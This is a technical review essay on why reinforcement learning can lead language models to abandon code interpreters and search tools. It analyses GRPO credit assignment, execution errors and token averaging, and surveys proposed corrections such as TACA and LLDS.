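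Giving up a tool is efficient only if the model can do the tool's work itself. Cui and colleagues studied when this happens by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without image tools, four times each. The gap in accuracy with and without tools peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later shrank to 3.6. Accuracy with tools was still rising when the gap began to shrink, which suggests that the model was learning to do part of the tools' work.

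They measured this on questions that the starting model got wrong but could answer when given the right tool output. They calculated the share of these that the tool-trained model could later answer without tools but the model trained without tools could not. This share reached about 19% and then fell to 14% when the needed detail survived the software's shrinking of the image for the model, but it stayed near 2%, about the level of noise, when the detail was lost. Higher-resolution images removed most of the difference.

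A model can thus learn to replace a tool that processes information it already has, but not one that supplies information it lacks. Ordinary training only partly replaced even the first kind of tool. Cui and colleagues raised the share to 42% by gradually withdrawing the tools and rewarding the model for predicting their output.

By this criterion, a model should often be able to replace a code interpreter, because a mathematics problem normally states everything the code needs. The practical limit is probably the length of the calculation that the model can carry out in text without a mistake.

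### A task that needs execution

*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a puzzle whose calculation can be made longer without changing the number of options in the final choice. A hidden formula combines many terms with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Each term is 1 only if its own switch bit and three particular bits out of twelve data bits are all 1. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 rows of bits with the formula's output for each row. It must name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

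To solve it, you compute the *g* known terms for every row and XOR them with the row's output. This leaves the value of the next term, because its switch is always on and all later switches are off. In rows where that value is 1, the term's three data bits must all be 1, so the bits that are 1 in all of these rows are normally the answer. A short program can do this for any *g*, but doing it in text takes more work with each added term.

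Koplow and colleagues tested two frontier models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On puzzles with 15 known terms, Sol solved all ten without code and Opus solved six, while both solved all ten with code. On puzzles with 255 known terms, Sol solved one out of 100 without code and Opus solved none. With code, Sol solved 44 of the 46 that ran to completion, and Opus solved 49 of 50. Sol would therefore lose no accuracy by giving up code on the short puzzles, but it would fail nearly all of the long ones.

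The benefit came from running the code, not from writing a program or having several turns to reconsider. The researchers let two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, use code to solve a step with 31 known terms. They then stopped the models from running code but kept the whole history, including the successful program and its output. Each model got new rows for the next step, made a prediction and could revise it up to three times. The smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0% and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%, both no better than guessing.

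This task is artificial and designed to defeat shortcuts, and nobody trained these models to solve it in text. It proves that models can perform much worse when they don't use an interpreter, but not that typical training problems resemble it. For competition mathematics, *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared a model that had an interpreter with a text-only one, grouping problems by how much they depend on computation. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with the interpreter did about 9% better when each model had 256 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the benefit could be quite different with a single attempt.

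### Observations that decide between the two views

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the trained model with one that still uses the interpreter, separately on easy and hard problems. Trainers can group problems by the length of the calculation or by how often the model solves them in text. If the model that still uses the interpreter is no better in any group, the test has detected no loss. If it is clearly better on problems with long calculations, the trained model has lost something useful, even if the two models' average scores are close.

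A trainer who can't do a second run can instead test a checkpoint saved before tool use fell, giving it the interpreter and several attempts at each problem the final model fails. If the checkpoint reliably solves some of them with code, the model lost a useful skill during training. If it solves none, the result is less informative, because the checkpoint may not yet have learned to write good enough code.

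The order of events also helps distinguish efficiency from early loss of a skill. A model that is becoming more efficient should first catch up in text-only accuracy on problems that once needed code, and then make fewer calls. A model that is losing the skill too early makes fewer calls while much of its code still crashes and before the tool gap has ever been positive. The pilot by Hong and colleagues looks like an early loss, since the model stopped writing code while the code was still buggy. Kim and colleagues' run fits efficiency better, because Mini-o3 already knew how to zoom.

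Finally, whether giving up the interpreter is a loss depends on which calls disappear. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts cases by whether a particular model needs the tool and whether it makes the call. On arithmetic, the rate of needed calls that the model didn't make was 14.5% for Qwen3-4B, 30.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem, with a 38.2% rate of unnecessary calls. The paper measured finished models, but a trainer could track both rates during training. A model that is becoming more efficient would make fewer unnecessary calls and keep making the ones it needs.

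## Why text-only answers win early in training

A model can stop calling the interpreter even if it would eventually do better with it, because each training update depends only on which attempts score better now. The simplest case, a choice between answering with code and answering in text alone, shows how bad the early code has to be for this to happen.

### A choice between code and text

Suppose a language model begins each attempt by either using code, with probability q, or answering in text alone. Its answer is correct with probability p_code if it uses code and p_text if it doesn't. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

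J = q·p_code + (1 − q)·p_text

Training doesn't set q directly. It changes the model's weights, and these determine the log-odds of choosing code, θ = ln(q / (1 − q)). When θ is zero, the model uses code half the time. A small increase in θ raises q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the slope of the average reward is

dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)(p_code − p_text)

Updates move θ in the direction that increases expected reward. Since q(1 − q) is always positive, code becomes rarer whenever its current average reward is lower than text's. The formula has no term for how accurate code could become with practice. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the average step but not its direction.

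Execution errors enter through p_code. Let e be the execution success rate, a the accuracy when the code runs, and r the accuracy after a failure. If each attempt with code makes one call, then

p_code = e·a + (1 − e)·r

As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from any experiment, take a = 0.6, r = 0.1 and p_text = 0.4:

| Execution success rate (e) | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in text | Use of code |
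| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Declines |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Declines |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Break-even |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Grows |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Grows |

Code that runs gives the right answer 60% of the time here, compared with 40% for text, but the model still gradually uses code less if half its calls crash. A trainer who looked only at the calls that ran would wrongly expect the model to favor code.

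The break-even point is e = (p_text − r) / (a − r), so it rises as text accuracy improves and falls as recovery improves. If text accuracy rises to 0.5, code must run without errors 80% of the time to break even, and at 0.6 it must do so every time. Text reasoning usually improves during training, so the break-even point can rise while the model is still learning to code. If recovery improves to r = 0.3 instead, with p_text back at 0.4, code breaks even when a third of calls run without errors.

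Some trainers penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, which might seem enough to keep some code alive. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the best policy under such a penalty when each way of answering has a fixed success rate. Applied to the choice between code and text, their result is

final log-odds = starting log-odds + (p_code − p_text) / β

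where β is the weight of the penalty. They give 0.001 as a typical value. A deficit of five percentage points then lowers the log-odds by 50, which leaves practically no code. The penalty would have to be fifty times stronger for a model that started at 50% code to keep using it in about a quarter of its attempts.

### How the decline feeds itself

In the example, the model only has to raise its execution success rate from 50% to just over 60% for code to score higher than text. But it practises only on the code it writes, and it writes less and less code while code scores below text. The table shows how quickly the model stops writing code with 32 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, the sizes used in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*.

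| Share of attempts with code | Groups of eight with no code | Attempts with code per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% | 128 |
| 20% | 17% | 51 |
| 10% | 43% | 26 |
| 5% | 66% | 13 |
| 2% | 85% | 5 |

The 85% in the last row is 0.98⁸. These groups offer no comparison between code and text, and no code to learn from.

Even if the model's code suddenly improved, the model would return to using code slowly. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the model uses code in half of its attempts and about 0.02 when it uses code in 2% of them, so the same advantage moves the log-odds of using code about 13 times more slowly at 2%. With a constant advantage and small steps, going from 2% back to 50% takes about four times as long as going from 10% back to 50%.

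One run in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* came close to this state. Over the first 100 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Feng and colleagues' ReTool method called the tool in only 1.49% of attempts, and it made no calls in 73 of those steps.

Whether a model keeps using code depends on whether it gets better at coding before it learns to choose text instead. Changing which approach the model chooses may be easier than making it better at either one. Chen and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics, without an interpreter, and sorted the answers by approach. The models shifted strongly towards the approaches that already succeeded most often, while the success rate of each approach often stayed about the same. Coding skill can improve during reinforcement learning, as it did in Li and colleagues' runs, but their model used code often enough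 at the start to practise it a lot.

### More than two ways to answer

With two options, the better one always gains probability, but with three, a good option that is rare can lose probability to a mediocre one that is common.

Suppose a model writes simple loops in 5% of attempts, answers in text in 70%, and writes complicated code in the other 25%. The shares match one of Chen and colleagues' examples, but the accuracies are invented: 0.6 for the loops, 0.4 for text and 0.1 for the complicated code. Average accuracy is 0.335. Training changes a score for each option, from which the model's probabilities follow, and the slope for each score is

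share of the option × (its accuracy − average accuracy)

This gives 0.05 × 0.265 = 0.013 for the loops and 0.70 × 0.065 = 0.046 for text. Both scores rise, but the score for text rises more than three times as fast, so the share of loops falls at first, even though they are the most accurate option.

Chen and colleagues proved that the best option eventually wins if the success rates stay fixed, but the wait can be very long. Their bound on it can grow faster than exponentially as the best option becomes rarer relative to the others. A trainer with a limited budget may therefore see only the early stage, when text appears to be winning permanently. Chen and colleagues also showed that a short period of supervised training can avoid much of the wait by making the best option more common beforehand.

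### What tools cost an untrained model

All this assumes that answers using code start out less accurate than text-only answers. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* provides direct evidence of this for small models. It tested two Qwen2.5 models before any further training, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to run Python at least once. With the second prompt, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.96% to 5.51% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 31.56% to 20.17% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The table lists the benchmarks roughly from easiest to hardest.

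| Benchmark | 1.5B, ordinary prompt | 1.5B, told to use Python | 3B, ordinary prompt | 3B, told to use Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 59.4% | 16.3% | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| MATH500 | 38.8% | 10.5% | 56.7% | 38.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 15.6% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 17.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.5% | 2.7% | 22.2% | 14.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

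Execution errors probably account for only part of the loss. The prompt also required separate tags for reasoning, code and answers, and a model that garbled the tags or misread the output would lose points as well.

The losses were largest on the easy problems, and both AIME scores rose slightly for the 3-billion-parameter model. This pattern works against code use, because much of the early training signal comes from easy problems, where the model needs code least. GRPO learns little from problems that the model almost never solves. At a success rate of 4%, about 72% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so they have no effect on the model. On an easy problem, seven text answers may be correct while the one attempt with code crashes and fails, and that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

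Code can overtake text-only answers despite a poor start. The 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 11 points lower with code than with text alone. After training with tools, the best ordinary method brought it to 39.90%, about 3.5 points above the 36.37% reached by the same model trained in text alone.

The paper's training statistics for the 1.5-billion-parameter model can also be used to estimate p_code and p_text in a run where the model stopped using its tool. In that run, which used ReTool, about 28% of the attempts with a call were correct, compared with 49% of those without. Under the formula, tool use can decline only if p_code is lower than p_text, as these estimates suggest. The two groups aren't fully comparable, since the calls may have come mostly from early steps, when the model was weaker overall, or from harder problems. In a run with the paper's own method, which protects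 tool calls, 55% of the attempts with calls were correct, compared with 25% of the rest.

However, 79% of the calls in the ReTool run executed successfully, well above the break-even rate in the example, so crashes alone can't explain a 21-point gap. The model must have gained little from code that ran, and weak reasoning around the code was probably a large part of the problem.

### A switch to text without an interpreter

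A model can also stop writing code when it has no interpreter to run it. The Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialize in mathematics, sometimes reason by writing Python even when nothing will execute it. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained these models with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They counted an answer as code if it contained the word "python". They do not describe an interpreter, so execution errors presumably played no part.

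The models switched almost entirely from code to ordinary language. Language had been more accurate than code on the training problems from the start, as the choice model would predict. The researchers also compared the two styles before training by sampling 144 answers per test problem. Language was better on AIME and MATH500, and code was better on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems. The switch therefore fits the gains on AIME and MATH500, but on Minerva the models gave up the style that had worked better.

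Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why the models did worse on Minerva, but the evidence for that link is weak. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%. Its score fell, from 70.7% to 65.1%, only when it had 256 attempts per problem and needed just one correct answer. A similar measure also fell on AIME 2024, from 75.9% to 67.8%, even though language had worked better than code there, so losing code can't be the whole explanation.

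They also suggest why training might favour the more common style even when both are equally good. In a toy problem with 50 possible actions, two of them correct, they compared supervised training with a simple form of reinforcement learning. After ten updates, supervised training had made the two correct actions equally likely, whereas reinforcement learning favoured the one that had been more likely at the start. As in the three-way example, this happens because each option's slope is proportional to its current share.

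*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that on logic puzzles, rewarding correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B use less code, but random rewards and rewards for the right format had no significant effect. Random rewards are the same on average for code and text, so p_code − p_text is zero and the formula predicts no systematic change. This is good evidence that the difference in average reward between code and text caused the switch in that model.

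If GRPO's clipping amplifies a model's existing habits, a model that begins mostly in text might drift further towards text even if text and code earn the same reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes an unresolved dispute over why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that clipping amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that test problems leaked into the model's earlier training, and a third is the model's strength.

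### How to isolate execution errors

Most of this evidence is correlational. A model that writes broken code often reasons badly too, and hard problems cause both crashes and wrong answers. The pilot by Hong and colleagues has the same limitation. Low e and low a both reduce p_code, so a falling code ratio could come from either or both.

An experiment could separate them by making calls fail at random. Several runs would start from one checkpoint whose code usually works, with the same problems, prompt, reward and length limits. In each run, the researchers would replace the output of a fixed share of working calls, say 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, with a realistic error message. Because the failures are random, the reasoning behind the failed calls would be as good on average as that behind the rest. Resubmitting the same code should produce the same error, or the model could learn to repeat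 its calls.

Under the choice model, with the accuracies from the example and a natural execution success rate of 80%, code scores 0.50 and text 0.40. Replacing a share f of the working outputs with errors lowers the success rate e to 0.8 × (1 − f), which reaches the break-even point of 0.6 at f = 25%. The code ratio should therefore rise in runs where f is below 25% and fall in runs where it is above. If the ratio fell equally fast in all runs, execution errors would not be the cause.

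Three further runs would test the main alternatives:

- Calls that run but return plausible wrong results would lower a while leaving e unchanged.
- A random reward would show whether the code ratio drifts without any difference in payoff.
- A prompt that describes the interpreter but forbids its use would measure the cost of the description alone.

The last run matters because the tool description alone may explain why Cheng and colleagues' model did worse when Python was available. The effect isn't always large. When Ma and colleagues isolated it for image tools, the description alone corrected about 1% of Qwen3-VL's answers and turned about 1% from right to wrong.

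No published study appears to have run this experiment with a code interpreter. The closest, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026), trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and other details. It made tool calls fail at random during training, at different rates in different runs, with a message that the tool was unavailable, and kept everything else the same. It then tested the trained models with tools that always worked. Test success changed little at failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final success rate dropped significantly.

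The example attempts that the researchers used for supervised training averaged 9.2 calls. With 10% of calls failing, about 62% of attempts of that length would have at least one failed call, compared with 38% at a failure rate of 5%. Wu and colleagues think the failures left the model with too few successful attempts to learn from.

The errors occurred at random, so the experiment shows that execution errors alone can damage training. But a model can't plan these trips without looking things up, so text-only answers were never competitive, and the results provide little evidence about whether errors make models stop using tools. The paper also doesn't report how often the models used tools in these runs.

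Errors during training can even make a model more persistent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared a model trained with reliable tools and one trained with various disturbances, testing both on temporary tool errors. The model trained with reliable tools failed 808 tests, and in 47.0% of those failures (about 380) it gave up without making the next call. The model trained with disturbances failed 702 tests and gave up this way in 34.2% of them (about 240). A second call can overcome a temporary error, so practice with such errors can raise r. If r reaches p_text, and working code is still more accurate than text, no rate of execution errors can make text the better choice.

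## How blame for a wrong answer falls on tool calls

The choice model treats each attempt as one decision between code and text, but the actual update applies to every token the model wrote. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so tool calls can be blamed for errors elsewhere in the attempt. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* derives when this blame outweighs the credit from correct attempts, measures the balance during training, and proposes a correction called TACA (Transition-Aware Credit Assignment).

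Misplaced blame seems to be common. *TAPO* (2026), which deals with models that use search tools to answer questions about images, matches calls in failed attempts with equivalent calls in successful ones. With a moderate matching threshold, more than half of the failed attempts contained blame that this method could correct. *TACO* (2026) points out that praise is also misplaced when an attempt ends correctly without any help from its code, so the effect on tool use depends on praise and blame combined.

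### When the total turns negative

The analysis uses a multi-turn version of GRPO, MT-GRPO, which computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward over turns instead of attempts. A turn is one stretch of the model's writing, ending in a tool call or an answer, so an attempt with four turns counts four times. If the correct attempts in a group contain M₊ turns in total and the wrong ones M₋, the advantages are

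A₊ = √(M₋ / M₊) for correct attempts, and A₋ = −√(M₊ / M₋) for wrong ones

Suppose three of four attempts are correct. Each correct attempt has two turns, a 40-token tool call and then the answer. The wrong attempt has four turns, with 200 tokens of tool calls in the first three.

| | Three correct attempts | One wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns in total | 6 | 4 |
| Tool tokens in total | 120 | 200 |
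| Tool tokens per turn | 20 | 50 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.816 | −1.225 |
| Sum of advantages over tool tokens | +98 | −245 |

The total is about −147, although most attempts succeeded and every successful attempt used the tool.

The general formula shows why. If d₊ and d₋ are the tool tokens per turn in correct and wrong attempts, then

total credit on tool tokens = √(M₊M₋) × (d₊ − d₋)

In this example, the total is √24 × (20 − 50) = −147. The square root is always positive, so the total is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign, because MT-GRPO's advantages sum to zero across turns (6 × 0.816 = 4 × 1.225). They would also sum to zero across tool tokens if every turn contained the same number of them. The result is exact when the reward has two possible values and the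 update uses attempts the current model has just written.

Some training software, including the code that Li and colleagues released for TORL, computes the mean and standard deviation over whole attempts instead of turns, as standard GRPO does. The sign of the total then depends on the number of tool tokens per attempt, which in the example is 40 for correct attempts and 200 for the wrong one. The advantages become +0.577 and −1.732, and the total falls to −277. Wrong attempts often contain more calls, so standard GRPO can make the problem worse.

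### What happened in a real run

The researchers measured these quantities while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics with MT-GRPO for 500 steps. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 38.95% at step 200, then fell to 26.64%, below the text-only reference's 35%. The table compares the averages before and after the peak.

| Measurement | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
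| Code ratio | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Execution success rate | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus wrong | −24 | −122 |

The total credit on tool tokens was negative in 404 of the 500 batches. Hard problems alone don't explain the imbalance, because wrong attempts still contained 138 more tool tokens per turn than correct ones on LIMR, an easier training set where 78% of attempts were correct at step 300.

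Although tool calls received negative credit in four out of five batches, the model used the tool slightly more often. The quality of its code declined instead.

A likely reason is that most tokens in a call determine what the code does, not whether the model writes code. When an update makes one token less likely, the alternatives at the same position become more likely, and inside a code block those are mostly other code. The model chooses directly between calling the tool and answering only at the marker that opens the call. Negative credit on a long code block could therefore push the model towards different and perhaps worse code without making it call the tool less. The reported figures sum credit over whole calls, so they can't confirm this.

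This run doesn't establish whether the broken code or the negative credit came first. Broken code leads to more calls in wrong attempts, which makes the credit more negative, which may in turn make the code worse. The execution success rate and the token gap deteriorated together, as one would expect from such a loop, but the same would happen if some other fault were making the code worse and the credit merely followed.

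### Why long wrong attempts count for more

To make an update, the software combines all the tokens in a batch. Many systems use token averaging, which gives every token the same weight, so an attempt of 1,000 tokens counts five times as much as one of 200. The alternative is to average within each attempt and then give all attempts equal weight.

In the example, suppose each correct attempt is 200 tokens long and the wrong one 1,000. Tool calls then make up 20% of every attempt. With equal weight per attempt, the average credit on tool tokens is

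(3 × 0.2 × 0.816 − 0.2 × 1.225) / 4 = +0.061

With token averaging, it is −147 / 1,600 = −0.092. The same attempts with the same advantages now discourage tool calls on balance. In general, the difference between the two averages is

token average − attempt average = Cov(length, credit per token) / mean length

where "credit per token" is an attempt's tool credit divided by its length. If longer attempts tend to have lower credit, token averaging pulls the total down.

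In the 500-step run, token averaging changed the credit from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and from negative to positive in five. The credit was negative in 80.8% of batches, but would have been negative in 8.2% if each attempt had been weighted equally.

I would treat the 73.6% as an upper estimate of the effect of token averaging alone, because both cases in the comparison use turn-based advantages. These advantages sum to zero over turns but not over attempts. In the example, they sum to +1.22 over the four attempts (3 × 0.816 − 1.225), so weighting attempts equally gives positive credit to nearly everything, including ordinary reasoning. If the advantages also came from attempt averages, tool credit in the example would be exactly zero rather than positive.

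Developers had reason to adopt token averaging because giving every attempt equal weight causes problems with long attempts. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement learning techniques, explains that equal weighting gives each token in a long attempt little influence. Long wrong answers then get too small a penalty, and the model may learn less from long correct ones. A trainer who switches to equal weighting to protect tool calls could bring those problems back.

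Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose a compromise. They average over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong attempts, then weight the two averages by the number of attempts in each. If *k* of *G* attempts are correct, the objective is

(k/G) × token average over correct attempts + ((G − k)/G) × token average over wrong attempts

A long wrong attempt can now outweigh a shorter wrong attempt, but not the correct ones. With ordinary GRPO advantages, the method also gives tool calls zero total credit in the example. Huang and colleagues tested it on text-only reasoning with two small models and two training sets. After 500 steps, it beat token averaging in all four comparisons by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, though equal weighting was marginally better in one of them. It is unknown whether the method preserves tool use.

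Some developers of tool-using models have moved away from token averaging. In *EviRover*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate and count objects in images with ten tools, including a Python interpreter. They gave each attempt equal weight because a few unusually long attempts could otherwise dominate an update.

### How retries add to the blame

Models often call the interpreter again after an error. In the paper's experiments, wrong attempts contained more of these retries than correct ones. Every retry in a wrong attempt gets the attempt's negative advantage, even one that fixes the bug and returns the right number.

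The effect can occur without unusually long code. Suppose every call in the example takes 40 tokens. If the wrong attempt makes one call and then answers, all four attempts have 20 tool tokens per turn, and the total credit is zero. If the first call crashes and the model retries twice before answering wrongly, the wrong attempt has 120 tool tokens in four turns, or 30 per turn, and the total becomes −49. The wrong attempt's average rises because every attempt ends with one turn that contains no call, which lowers the average less in a long attempt than in a short one.

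Retries also lengthen the attempt, which gives it more weight under token averaging. Execution errors can affect training even though the reward has no term for them, because they change how many tool tokens end up in wrong attempts. This is one of the few proposed links between errors and tool use that a trainer can compute directly from stored attempts.

### The three corrections in TACA

TACA adjusts the advantages of certain tokens and adds some supervised training, but doesn't change the reward or the token averaging. Its three parts are Advantage Projection, Decision Contrast and Supervised Replay.

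**Advantage Projection** removes negative total credit. For each problem, it computes the mean advantage Ā over all tool tokens in the group and adds the same offset to each of them:

b = max(−Ā, 0)

In the example, Ā = −147 / 320 = −0.459, so b is 0.459. Adding b raises the advantage of tool tokens from +0.816 to +1.276 in correct attempts and from −1.225 to −0.765 in the wrong attempt. The tool-token advantages then sum to zero (120 × 1.276 = 200 × 0.765, apart from rounding). Reasoning and answer tokens keep their original advantages. If the tool-token total is already positive, no advantages change.

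A uniform offset is the smallest correction that works, measured by the sum of squared changes. It also keeps the gap of 2.04 between tool tokens in correct and wrong attempts, so the model still learns from the outcome. But it doesn't separate good calls from bad ones. A working call in the wrong attempt still has a negative advantage, though a smaller one, and a crashed call in a correct attempt is rewarded even more than before.

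**Decision Contrast** deals with the choice to call the tool. It compares the mean reward of attempts that used the tool with that of attempts that answered directly:

U = n / (n + η) × (mean reward with tool − mean reward without)

Here *n* is the size of the smaller set, and η shrinks U when that set is small. TACA adds a multiple of U to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call, and subtracts the same amount from the advantage of the tokens that open a direct answer. Suppose six of eight attempts use the tool and two answer directly. If four of the six tool attempts and one of the two direct answers are correct, the average rewards differ by 0.167. With η = 2, U = 2/4 × 0.167 = 0.083, which slightly favours using the tool.

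When text does better, U is negative and pushes the model toward text. Decision Contrast could therefore speed up the shift to text early in training, when code is still unreliable. It also has no effect when every attempt in a group makes the same choice, as in the four-attempt example. In TACA, any protection at that stage has to come from replay and from Advantage Projection, whose offset also applies to the opening marker.

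**Supervised Replay** stores tool calls from correct attempts, along with everything that preceded them, and trains the model to reproduce a random sample at each update. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the stored tool tokens:

L = −(1/M) Σ log π(token | what came before it)

where M is the number of tool tokens in the sample and π is the current model's probability. TACA draws up to 32 stored calls per update. Since this is supervised training, it can only make those calls more likely. It also keeps working when the current batch contains no calls at all, provided that the buffer still holds some. The buffer accepts calls according to the final answer, not according to whether the code ran, so it can preserve broken calls from attempts that recovered.

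### Did the corrections help?

The researchers trained four models on mathematics problems and averaged the results over six tests, with 32 answers per question:

| Model | Text-only training | MT-GRPO | TACA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.3% | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.4% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 13.6% | 15.2% |

An interpreter added almost nothing to the smallest Qwen model's score under MT-GRPO and about five points under TACA. These models had started at a disadvantage with tools, so a method that only protected their initial habits is unlikely to have produced such gains. The smallest model's success rate in a simulated online shop also rose from 56.8% to 67.2%, and its average score on programming problems rose from 42.0 to 53.7. More than half of the programming gain came from one of four equally weighted sources,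 where the score rose from 25 to 50.

Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about three points, to 30.3% without Advantage Projection, 30.6% without Decision Contrast and 30.2% without Supervised Replay. All three parts seem useful, but the study has no run with Advantage Projection alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from fixing negative credit and how much from giving the model extra practice at successful calls.

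The clearest case of tool abandonment in the paper is the ReTool run, in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never called its tool. With TACA, the same model called it in 75.76% of attempts over the first 100 steps. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same, at 49.17% for ReTool and 48.09% for TACA, so anyone judging by that figure alone would have preferred the ReTool run. On the six tests, however, the ReTool model finished at 28.6%, 4.6 points below the TACA model.

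This is good evidence that TACA can sustain tool use, but weaker evidence that negative credit causes models to abandon their tools. The detailed credit measurements come from the 3-billion-parameter MT-GRPO run, in which the model kept calling its tool. The paper gives no such measurements for the ReTool run, in which the model stopped. An obvious experiment would be to compute the credit on opening markers in a run where the model is abandoning its tool, then apply Advantage Projection alone and see whether the decline in tool calls stops.

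The evidence is also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the Llama model had only one billion. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between otherwise identical runs. Llama's gain of 1.6 points could be partly luck. The gains on the Qwen models are larger and are all in the same direction, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

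### When good calls become less likely

An update based on one attempt also changes the probability of similar attempts, so adding up advantages doesn't fully show what the update will do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that this spillover can make a correct attempt less likely even though its own advantage is positive.

Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained to answer factual questions using a search engine. In one pair of attempts at the question of who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league competition, both made nearly the same search and got the same documents. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the checker marked as wrong. GRPO then made the search in the first attempt more likely and the almost identical search in the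 second less likely.

According to their analysis, two conditions make the downward push outweigh the upward one. The first is that the model's internal representations of a correct and a wrong attempt are similar, so a penalty on the wrong one also lowers the probability of the correct one. The second is that the model considered the wrong attempt unlikely, which produces a larger correction per token.

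Both conditions became more common as training went on. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct attempt. As the model got better at searching, more of its wrong attempts began with a good search, so more good searches were blamed for wrong answers. From about step 80, wrong attempts were also consistently less probable than correct ones.

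In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, the probability of correct attempts stayed flat at first, even as the reward rose, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120. After that it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. They also took the 3-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, applied one update for a single question, and measured how the probability of correct attempts at that question changed. Between steps 120 and 140, it fell for more than half of the questions.

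Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a successful action becomes less likely. An action here is one turn, such as a search. For each action in an attempt with a non-negative advantage, the penalty is

Σ max(0, log old probability − log new probability)

summed over the action's tokens, and it applies only if the action as a whole has become less likely. With a weight of 0.2, or 0.3 for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, this prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred within 300 steps in all four Qwen models. A weight of 0.01 only delayed it by about 20 steps. The average score of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model rose from 35.0% to 48.0%, even though the comparison used the best version of the plain GRPO model from before its collapse.

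The Qwen models kept searching at about the same rate while the probabilities fell, so here again the damage may not show up in how often a model makes calls. Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, gave up searching under plain GRPO and answered from memory, with an average score of 21.2%. With LLDS, it learned to search once per question and scored 37.4%. When Deng and colleagues then weakened the penalty on answer tokens to discourage the model from answering too soon, it began to search several times and scored 42.7%.

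This account is plausible for a code interpreter but untested. A program that sets up a problem correctly may well appear in both right and wrong attempts, as a good search does. But code can crash, while a search normally returns some documents, so we can learn little about execution errors from Deng and colleagues' results. The success of LLDS doesn't prove their explanation either, because preserving successful behaviour might help against several kinds of instability.

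Still, their advice is easy to follow. Trainers should track the log-probability of correct attempts, ideally separately for each action, because it can start falling long before the reward does. The credit total in TACA would not reveal this problem whenever correct attempts contain more tool tokens than wrong ones, so trainers should log both measures.

### Giving each turn its own credit

If the trouble comes from spreading one number over a whole attempt, a natural response is to give each turn a number of its own. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, do this for models that write Python. Their method, GTPO, gives each turn a reward *r* and then a return *R*, which also includes the rewards of later turns:

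R at turn j = r at j + γ × (r at j + 1) + γ² × (r at j + 2) + …

GTPO gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, only at the last turn, and a penalty of 0.1 for a malformed call at the turn where it occurs. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value for each turn back. GTPO then subtracts the mean return over all turns from each return and divides by the standard deviation.

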